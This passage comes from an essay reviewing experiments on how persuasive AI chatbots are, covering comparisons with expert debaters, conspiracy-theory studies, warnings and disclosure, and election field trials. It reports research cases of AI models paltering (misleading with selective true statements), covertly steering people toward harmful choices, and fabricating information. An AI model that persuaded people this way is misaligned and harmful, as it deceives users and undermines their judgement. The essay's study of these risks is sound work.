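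Accountability is a mixed case. The campaign can keep a record of every conversation for an auditor to read, which makes its system easier to supervise than a volunteer on a doorstep. But an auditor can't quickly prove who was right, and voters may wait years to find out whether a treaty worked, if they ever do. Such feedback made a large difference in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which an AI adviser gave people wrong advice on a question they had confidently answered correctly. Some people had learned the right answer after each of four earlier conversations. They accepted the wrong advice 67% of the time if the adviser had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Among people who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing a good record made people more willing to follow one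 bad piece of advice, but without feedback they could not learn to distrust a consistently bad adviser.

Time would be the easiest condition for the campaign to meet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that AI's advantage comes from how fast it produces text and how much information it puts into a conversation. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's messages were typically about four times as long as those of human advisers, though they arrived at similar intervals. The campaign's system could offer fewer facts, send them in writing and ask for no decision that day. This would help a listener who needs an evening to think, but not one who lacks the background to judge the argument. Weeks of rereading Velikovsky would not have helped Alexander, because he would have needed thirty years of study to master ancient history.

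### A persuader that tells only the truth

The virtuoso persuader is already forbidden to lie, and that rule alone might be enough to protect the listener. Costello and colleagues tested a similar rule by telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, either for or against a conspiracy theory. Without this instruction, the model raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it. With the instruction, it raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0. The researchers' fact-checking system classed 91% of the theories as false, so the instruction weakened the case for falsehoods far more than the case against them. In the Bayesian example, this means it lowered *f* much more than *t*, so being persuaded became better evidence.

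Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In some of these, it began setting out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it tried to promote the theory, its effect was about 64% of what it had been earlier. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations under the truth instruction, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

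Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as Daphne misled Charles about the shop. The model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, or put true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. A fact-checker who examines such claims one at a time will find no errors.

Human campaigners also use true statements to mislead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading, and that what matters is whether AI does better or worse. A persuader that never lied might well improve on the average campaign. But listeners are used to the average campaign and have some idea how much to discount it. If a persuader gets every detail right, they may conclude that they can trust its overall message too.

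A truthful system could reduce this danger by answering questions about its selectivity. Tarsney discusses a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues that users should ask an AI system whether they would change their minds after a day's independent research. Tarsney doubts that this is enough, because people who receive an advert often can't ask anything, trusting users may not think to ask, and a capable system might find a misleading answer that is not strictly false. In a conversation about the treaty, the listener can at least ask, and the campaign could have its system answer the question without being asked. If the system told her that a day's reading would probably leave her less convinced, it would be hard to accuse it of exploiting her ignorance, however well it had argued.

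## Experiments on what makes AI persuaders effective

If the treaty campaign's system persuades twice as many people as the volunteer does, it may have given them better reasons or overwhelmed their ability to judge reasons. We can't tell which from the number of people persuaded. Experimenters can begin to find out by removing something from an AI persuader, such as its speed or its facts, and measuring how much less persuasive it becomes.

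### From rough parity to a clear lead

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven early studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. But the people in such studies often had no particular reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Quiz takers followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 46% and 35%. Claude's overall lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question of the ten-question quiz.

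The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary members of the public. A team led by Kobi Hackenburg recruited experts as well as members of the public for the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The November 2026 version covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the team preregistered its plans for all four experiments before collecting the data. In the first three experiments, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Listeners did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

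The human persuaders included random members of the public, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance and held about five practice conversations each. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, earned £140 an hour and saw the issues a week ahead. The team also offered experts £1,000 cash bonuses.

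The AI systems still moved attitudes 6.0 points further than the elite debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers, whose effect was 6.9 points.

The AI's 6-point lead is small on a 100-point scale but large compared with the differences between human persuaders. The team estimated the standard deviation between persuaders of the same kind at about 0.7 points, less than an eighth of the AI's lead, and no individual human did better than the AI. These results fit well with both Tarsney's idea that people have roughly similar powers of persuasion and the worry that AI falls outside the human range.

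### Slowing the machine down

To find out why the AI was ahead, the team first tried to improve the human debaters. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The team then handicapped the AI by limiting its messages to about the length of a debater's and making it wait about as long as a debater before replying.

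| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Shortfall from the unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | none |

With these handicaps, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. The team thinks speed and length matter because they limit how much a persuader can fit into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the relationship was just as close among the human groups alone. Once the team adjusted for the number of claims, being an AI made no detectable difference to persuasive effect.

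Listeners' ratings suggest the same thing. When the team constrained the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much listeners learned from it each fell by nearly 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by only 6 or 7.

This is good evidence that the AI's output gave it the lead. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims did, because the team randomised speed and length together but did not randomise the claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had come closer to testing this by randomly giving AI models one of eight sets of instructions in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. Models told simply to be persuasive had an effect of 8.3 points, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6. Models that tried to reframe the issue around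 the listener's moral values, or used "deep canvassing", which relies on long and respectful conversation, did worse than those told simply to be persuasive. Giving the models information about the listener added less than half a point.

Confident wording is another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than its human rivals, which seemed to account for part of its lead. In the experiments with experts, however, AI used such words less often than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead.

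The tie is the most informative result for the skill-gap argument. When held to a human pace and length, AI argued about as well as a coached champion debater, but the experts could not match the volume it produced without those limits. A champion debater would also outmatch most listeners, yet hardly anyone thinks champions manipulate people just by arguing well.

### What listeners noticed and what stayed with them

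A listener who hears 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation has about 23 seconds for each, including the time she spends typing replies, so she can hardly check many of them. Listeners did not seem to notice when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Similarly, in Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, people whom an AI had argued towards a theory rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whom it had argued away from one.

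Listeners in these studies may still have been reasoning. Someone who cannot check a plausible claim may sensibly give it some weight, and a false claim will then persuade her as much as a true one, whether it comes from a machine or a volunteer. But a persuader who makes three times as many claims can also spread more errors. If 19% of claims are false, the overall figure in the 2025 study, there will be about seven false claims among 37 and two among 12. The share of false claims can also rise when a model is told to concentrate on information. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% of the time under others.

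An honest campaign may lose little persuasive power by correcting these errors. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims, and a campaign with enough true facts might persuade just as well without them.

The researchers who ran the experiments with experts suggest that the AI's long, fast messages may have left listeners less room to evaluate its claims and counter-argue. If so, this would support the skill-gap argument, because the AI would be weakening the ability that makes one-sided advocacy acceptable. The AI's effect should also fade faster than that of human persuaders, since psychologists have found that people tend to keep an opinion for less time if they adopted it without much thought.

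When 2,782 listeners rated the proposals again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, about 5% of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero. The team takes the lasting effect as a sign that listeners had not merely answered carelessly or tried to please the researchers.

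The follow-up is only weak evidence against the suggestion that AI persuades better than humans by preventing people from counter-arguing, because so little of either the AI's or the humans' effect remained. The 95% confidence interval for the human persuaders' remaining effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so they might have kept as much as a quarter of their original effect. An opinion could also last without much thought behind it if the listener remembers that the case seemed strong and never hears an objection.

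### Taking the facts away

Another approach is to keep the AI persuader and change its technique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the standard version, GPT-4 tried to talk each believer out of the theory by answering the reasons they had given, and belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 0-to-100 scale. Each of the other versions changed one feature.

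| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| Overt | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Adversarial | The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
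| Concise | The AI kept its messages as short as it could while still being persuasive | 13.8 points |

Only removing facts and argument clearly weakened the effect. In the No Facts version, the model still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the believer to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This version's weaker effect suggests that the model's persuasiveness did not come from playing on people's emotions.

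The AI also did not need a long conversation to build trust. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single message answering the believer's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Conversation may matter more on political questions, where the 2025 study found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

Facts are well suited to countering conspiracy theories, because there is usually plenty of evidence against them and believers may never have heard it. A campaign for a treaty whose merits are uncertain might have to rely more on other techniques. GPT-4 may also have been bad at emotional appeals.

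Announcing the AI's aim had only a small effect, which matters for accounts that require manipulation to be hidden. If people change their minds almost as much when they know what the persuader wants, concealment cannot explain much of the persuasion. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, and a different kind of disclosure had a large effect in a study of policy questions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a campaign's chatbot whose prompt, borrowed from the 2025 study, told it to persuade with facts without revealing that aim. When participants saw these instructions beforehand, the chatbot's effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3, and they reported more counter-arguing. Perhaps people object more to an order to hide an aim than to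 the aim itself. Or a persuader's motives may matter more to people when the subject is a policy than when it is the moon landing. In either case, the chatbot's facts had persuaded people partly because they did not know its instructions, so an open campaign like the treaty campaign should not expect to do as well.

The result for the Concise version fits poorly with the idea that the number of claims drives persuasion. The AI used about half as many words and made a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2 per conversation), but belief fell at least as far. The conflict may be smaller than it looks. In the experiments with experts, going from 37 claims to 12 reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, going from 26.2 to 17.7 should reduce it by roughly 4.2 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12), or about 1.5 points. The 95% interval for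 the Concise version runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, so a loss of that size is only just compatible with the data. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence, not on the amount of it. That would make sense when a believer has already explained her reasons, because the AI can then look for facts that address them.

### From opinions to donations and petitions

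The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether persuasion could get people to act, rather than just change their opinions. Listeners received a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. They first talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by just under 7p. When the team offered listeners a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

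Giving reasons may explain only part of this result. Claude had instructions to explain what donations achieve, but listeners also rated it above the canvassers on every other technique the team asked about. The largest differences were in helping them plan how they would give and in leading them from small commitments towards larger ones. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, since listeners were describing their impressions and not what Claude had done.

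*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that facts are what move people to act. In its two experiments, AI systems asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The instruction to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The instruction that got the most signatures let the AI combine facts with emotional appeals, anticipated regret and requests for growing commitment, and had an effect of 23.7 points. In both experiments, the instructions and models that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

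So the evidence about opinions does not show that AI gets people to act mainly by giving them reasons. If someone signs because the AI made her imagine regretting not signing, she is responding to a reason only if that regret would be deserved. But facts alone achieved about two-thirds of the combined approach's effect, so a campaign could give up the more doubtful techniques with a moderate loss of effect. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and getting supporters to act on their opinion is a smaller intrusion than changing it.

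### Whether more of a familiar technique is still the same technique

For opinions, AI's lead looks like more of something human advocates already do. People who made more claims also persuaded more, and Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might be as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. This helps the defender of the mechanism-only view. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them. On that description, a machine with accurate facts persuades as a well-briefed volunteer does, without manipulating anyone.

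A critic can accept all this and ask whether listeners really could inspect the reasons. The team does not know why the number of claims matters, so the critic and the defender can each find an explanation that suits them. Each claim may add a little weight. A long list may also be more likely to contain the one point that a particular listener cares about. If either is true, the listener is responding to reasons and the defender is right. But she may instead take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without considering what is on it, and then the AI's volume has changed how she makes up her mind. The dispute over how finely to describe a mechanism therefore depends partly on why the number of claims matters, which nobody has yet established.

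A critic can object that a compelling case proves little if the persuader could have made one for the other side. The models in the 2025 study defended a politically balanced set of positions, and they were most persuasive on average when instructed to supply facts. The same objection applies to championship debaters, who also train to argue either side. But a listener who overestimates what a persuader's case proves will make a larger error when the persuader is more persuasive.

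How a persuader chooses its facts may matter too. In part of the 2025 study, a second model predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that one. For open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation. Klenk would call this manipulation, because the system chose its replies for their effect. A defender who cares only about the listener's side of the exchange would say the system had learned to offer more information, though its claims also became slightly less accurate.

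The treaty campaign could avoid much of this dispute by holding its system to a human pace and length. Going by the experiments with experts, it would give up about 4 of 14 points and still persuade as well as a coached champion. It might refuse, arguing that more information leaves people better informed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* allows that this could be true if the information is accurate and people can absorb it. A campaign that gave this reason should be willing to check how much its listeners understood, as well as how far their views moved.

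### What a fourteen-minute chat leaves out

AI's advantage looks familiar partly because of how the experiments were designed. In the three experiments on attitudes, the team told every AI model to concentrate on information, because that had worked best before. The eight approaches in the 2025 study also came mostly from theories of how humans persuade one another. A far better persuader might discover a method that no one has listed. The system that chose among a dozen replies did select for whatever worked, and the replies it chose contained more facts, but existing models had written all of those replies under the same instructions.

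Present results cannot simply be extended to much more skilled persuaders either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add only about 3 points to its effect. OpenAI had added more than that by changing how it trained one version of GPT-4o after its initial training. They also mention theories that set hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. If those theories are right, the virtuoso persuader may never be much better than today's systems at a short political conversation, though it might still be far better at something else.

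Linch's broad sense of persuasion also includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies. The experiments did not compare AI with the people who are best at these, such as Bill Clinton in a room full of voters. Linch guesses that AI's persuasive ability in this broad sense is between that of a median person and that of a median professional. Most of the evidence for the upper end comes from contrived experiments, in which the donations were fractions of a pound.

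The experiment favoured the machine in some ways. Canvassers who had spent their careers talking to people had to type, and they could not paste in prepared answers or start writing before the listener had replied. They were also strangers to the listeners, whereas people often take political advice from friends they trust. The researchers paid listeners to take part. A real campaign first has to get people's attention, which Simon considers much harder than persuading them once they are listening.

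In other ways the setting may understate what a persuader could do. Ethical rules limit what researchers may try on people, and a single conversation gives an AI little time to learn what works on someone. Knowing a few facts about the listener added almost nothing in the 2025 study, but an assistant that had talked with her every day for a year would have learned which arguments had moved her before and when she was tired, and she might trust it. The decline in Claude's lead over ten quiz questions suggests that familiarity can make people more resistant, but those quiz takers could see the same adviser argue for one wrong answer after another. Someone whose assistant was right about nearly everything except the treaty would have much less reason for suspicion.

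## Experiments on whether audiences can resist and answer back

A listener who raises no objections may be unable to think of any, or she may not be trying. Only inability would support the skill-gap argument. Experimenters can start to tell the difference by keeping the persuader the same and changing what listeners know or expect. If listeners resist as soon as they have a reason to, they were already able to.

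### Counting objections

Psychologists have traditionally measured counter-arguing by thought-listing. People hear a message and write down what went through their minds, and judges count the thoughts that oppose it. This method can detect silent objections, but only those that people remember and choose to report. In a typed conversation, researchers can also look for objections in what the listener wrote. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave a language model pairs of transcripts and asked which of the two listeners had argued more. They used about 30 comparisons per transcript to place every listener on a single scale. Other studies ask people afterwards how much they argued. That is probably the weakest measure, because someone who notices that her opinion hasn't changed may conclude that she argued.

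Earlier research suggests that people resist persuasion better when they are prepared. In the early 1960s William McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. People who first read a weak attack on the belief and a rebuttal of it held out better against a strong attack than people who had read only arguments in its favour. McGuire called this inoculation. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1977 work on forewarning suggested that people who know a challenge is coming prepare objections in advance. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people build up knowledge of persuaders' motives and tactics, which helps them cope when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. All this work concerned ordinary human persuaders, but it shows that people can resist poorly for reasons other than inability, such as being unprepared.

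### Why argue with a machine?

People may not bother to argue with a speaker whose mind they think they can't change. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, conducted with S. Jung, in which participants typed to a partner about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants believed the partner was another participant, and others believed it was an AI. A language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own view, and changed their minds more.

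In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because an AI can't really hold an opinion or because its position is fixed in advance. When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants aimed to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer, whoever they thought had sent it. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much of AI's persuasiveness they explain.

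Greater skill does not explain this loss of resistance, because the same model argued in both conditions and only the hearer's belief about the speaker differed. In the treaty campaign, the loss would therefore be as large for the mass version, whose system is no better than a volunteer, as for the virtuoso version. A campaign might gain by replacing its volunteers with a machine that argues no better than they do.

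It may also explain a little of AI's lead over champion debaters. Listeners in those experiments did not know whether they were talking to an AI, but some may have guessed when 300 words arrived in under a second. If so, holding the AI to a human pace could have made it less persuasive partly because it seemed human and listeners were more willing to argue with it. This can't be the whole explanation, because human persuaders who made more claims also persuaded more.

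Other studies have found different effects when people know that the speaker is AI. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research in which people were more open to opposing policy positions from an AI than from a human. The researchers had expected this partly because people think AI has no wish to persuade them. But *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. These differences may depend on whether people see AI as a neutral source, a fixed program or a trick. If so, the results may change as people get used to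 AI that campaigns.

### Warnings and labels

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an "AI-generated" label, shown before and throughout a conversation, did not detectably change how much a campaign's chatbot persuaded people. Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of them in every group said they had talked to an AI. But showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its effect.

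Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a more general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political question with an AI instructed to change their views. Warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 48% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

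Shoppers seem harder to protect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of those who used an ordinary search page that favoured sponsored books, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers labelled the sponsored books and warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% still chose one, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance.

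| What people learned | Subject | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | British policy | None detectable |
| The AI's aim and instructions | British policy | Cut by about half |
| AI can be set up to persuade and may select information | American politics | Cut by about half |
| The AI was biased against their party | Economic policy | Cut by 28% |
| The AI would try to change their minds | Conspiracy theories they believed | None detectable |
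| The chatbot would promote some books, which had labels | Choice of an e-book | None detectable |

A few sentences of warning can't have made anyone cleverer or better informed about housing. If the warning halved the AI's effect, listeners who weren't warned must have had some resistance they weren't using.

The pattern may be fairly sensible. Each side of a disputed political question usually has decent arguments, so learning that a speaker is selecting facts is a good reason to discount what he says. There are far fewer facts to select in favour of a faked moon landing, and a believer who has just heard strong evidence against it has little reason to ignore that evidence because the AI wanted to change her mind. The book buyers' behaviour is harder to explain. Perhaps many did not mind which of several attractive books they got. But even with labels and a warning, people were poor at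 identifying afterwards which products the chatbot had favoured, scoring 35% on the researchers' measure.

### Resisting the truth

More counter-arguing does not always leave people with better opinions. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view on economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind, with instructions to remain truthful. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. These people wrote and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. Of this group, 22.1% gave up the misconception completely, compared with 34.4% of people who saw no such message. If the economists are right, the people who argued more were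 mostly defending mistaken beliefs.

That fits Tomaino's explanation of why arguing works. People who argue come up with reasons for the view they already hold, which makes them more attached to it. This doesn't help listeners whose original view was wrong.

The skill-gap argument concerns people's ability to assess a case, so it matters whether they resist bad cases more than good ones. Suppose a persuader wins a listener over 60% of the time when its claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false. If half its claims are true, and she rejects every claim that fails to win her over, her accuracy will be (0.60 + 0.50) ÷ 2, or 55%. A warning that halves both rates, to 30% and 25%, makes her harder to persuade but lowers her accuracy to (0.30 + 0.75) ÷ 2, or 52.5%. A warning that lowered the rates to 55% and 25% would raise her accuracy to 65%, because it would mainly increase her resistance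 to false claims.

Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that their experiments do not show whether their warning makes people more discerning or only more sceptical, and they call for work on improving discernment. There is some evidence that people can be discerning without any special warning. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers persuaded people of true answers more often than false ones, but only when people had been confident in their original answer. This suggests that people can to some extent tell a good case from a bad one when they already have a firm view, but much less when they are unsure, which is when they are most likely to want advice.

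### Advisers that people have no reason to doubt

The most alarming results come from experiments in which the AI hid its aim. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People discussed the decisions with a neutral AI agent, one that secretly steered them towards a harmful option, or one that did the same but also had a list of psychological tactics. In decisions about purchases, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, the rate was 28% in the paper's results section but 36% in its abstract. In decisions about personal conflicts, the rate was about 42% with the manipulative agents and 13% with the neutral one.

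The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates, so the agents did not need special expertise. Between 76% and 87% of people found the manipulative agents helpful. Of those who discussed purchases with the simpler manipulative agent, 13% mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, as did 29% of those whose agent had the list.

This is good evidence that a trusted adviser can lead people into bad decisions, but poor evidence that they couldn't have resisted, because nobody warned them. The treaty campaign is also open about its aim, and its system may not fabricate information, whereas the agent with the list sometimes did.

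Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people will come to trust AI models less if made-up facts poison the models. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support this only where people find out that the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. When a consistently wrong AI disagreed with them, it changed their minds 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. It then persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, about which they had been much less sure, although roughly 40% might have switched by chance. All participants had read at the start that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

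Afterwards, these participants recognised that the AI had often been wrong, but thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. People who cannot tell the two apart may not know what to guard against. Checking facts can catch occasional mistakes, but it may not reveal that an adviser is arguing for a fixed conclusion, because all the adviser's facts may be right.

### Corrections and second opinions

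People can also be helped after the conversation. In experiments by Costello and colleagues with 3,996 Americans, a second, corrective conversation with an AI more than reversed the increase in belief in conspiracy theories that the first had caused. The correction did not undo the effect when the first AI had argued against the theory, so people were not just reacting against whatever they had heard last.

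Conversations promoting a theory also raised people's belief in it more than their willingness to support it publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. With each of these models, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 percentage points, and none of those increases was statistically significant. Conversations against the theories reduced that share by 24 points. People may apply a stricter standard to what they share than to what they believe.

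A correction of this kind may not work as well against the treaty campaign. The second AI had specific false claims to rebut, but if the campaign's script contains only true claims, an opposing AI would have to supply what the script leaves out. It would also have to reach people before they vote, whereas the participants heard the correction immediately. The campaign's system could also respond to the correction. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees in which a language model defended its original answer more strongly the harder the consultants challenged it.

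An AI can widen a discussion without taking sides. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot supplied missing arguments to groups, and participants then expressed more distinct arguments themselves, even when they knew it was an AI. But an AI that argues against the persuader does not protect the user if the persuader controls it. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a second AI that raises objections in front of the user. As the title indicates, when this AI is persuaded, the user can be too.

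A chance to reconsider may achieve less on its own. Salvi and colleagues asked people to choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. In the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points, from between 30% and 39%. But nobody could swap their book for another, so people who regretted their choice might still have preferred the book to a dollar. To test delay properly, researchers would need to give some listeners an evening to read and talk to friends before deciding, and ask others to decide at once.

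### Whether resistance is lost, unused or recoverable

People are capable of a good part of the resistance they fail to show on political questions. The experiments with warnings show this, and so do Tomaino and Jung's experiments on more trivial subjects. People can recover some of the rest with help, such as feedback or a correction. None of these experiments shows that people have lost the ability to resist, or that they could find what a selective but accurate case leaves out.

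If listeners can resist but don't, the skill-gap argument loses much of its support, because the virtuoso's listener can still object, just as the volunteer's can. The campaign could still be at fault for relying on her not to object, for instance if it chose a machine because people don't argue with machines. The campaign can't honestly fix this by telling her that the system is open to persuasion when the system will argue for the treaty whatever she says. But it could pass objections to staff who can change the script, and tell her that it does.

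If people can regain their resistance with help, the argument applies to persuaders who act where that help is missing. The virtuoso version might then be acceptable when people have a clear warning, a rival system and time to decide, but wrong otherwise. The help may have to remain available, because using it does not necessarily teach people to manage alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a month-long study of 67 people, found that conversations with an AI reduced false beliefs but built no lasting skill at spotting false news. Warnings may also become less effective over time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that people could get used to disclosures, and that the honesty of a disclosure depends on the organisation that writes it.

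To fully support the skill-gap argument, an experiment would have to show that listeners had lost an ability, and neither their silence nor a large change of opinion is enough to show that. Researchers would have to give listeners every reasonable advantage: payment for reaching the right answer, a warning that the persuader could have argued the other side, access to other sources, and a day to think. A volunteer and a far superior AI would each argue for some true conclusions and some false ones, using only accurate statements. If listeners could tell the true conclusions from the false ones when the volunteer argued, but not when the AI did, the AI's skill would have taken away an ability they otherwise had. If they failed with both, the problem would be that they knew too little about the subject, and the same objection would apply to the volunteer's advocacy.

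Even that result would be about people who face the persuader alone, whereas members of an audience can share objections. If only one listener in 10,000 notices a weakness in the treaty's inspection plan, the virtuoso's single listener will almost certainly miss it, but about a thousand of ten million listeners should find it. Whether the others learn of it depends on whether those thousand can reach them.

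## Field studies and observation of persuasion at scale

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to a conversation that researchers set up, but a mass persuader has to find its own listeners. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* draws on the political scientist John Zaller, who divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The share of a population that a campaign wins over is therefore the share it reaches multiplied by the share of those people who accept the message. Most laboratory experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers arrange for participants to receive the message.

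### Conversations with voters before three elections

Lin and colleagues tested AI persuaders around real elections, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to the website Brewminate, American voters first explained their preferences in writing. They then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that had these explanations and was randomly assigned to support Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards him. Simon reports that relevant facts and evidence persuaded participants, as they had in the British experiments.

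The number of votes changed by a four-point shift on a preference scale depends on how many people started near the middle, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the researchers did not measure voting, and that the participants were volunteers who knew they were talking to a chatbot in an experiment. The effects were smaller in the United States than in the other two countries.

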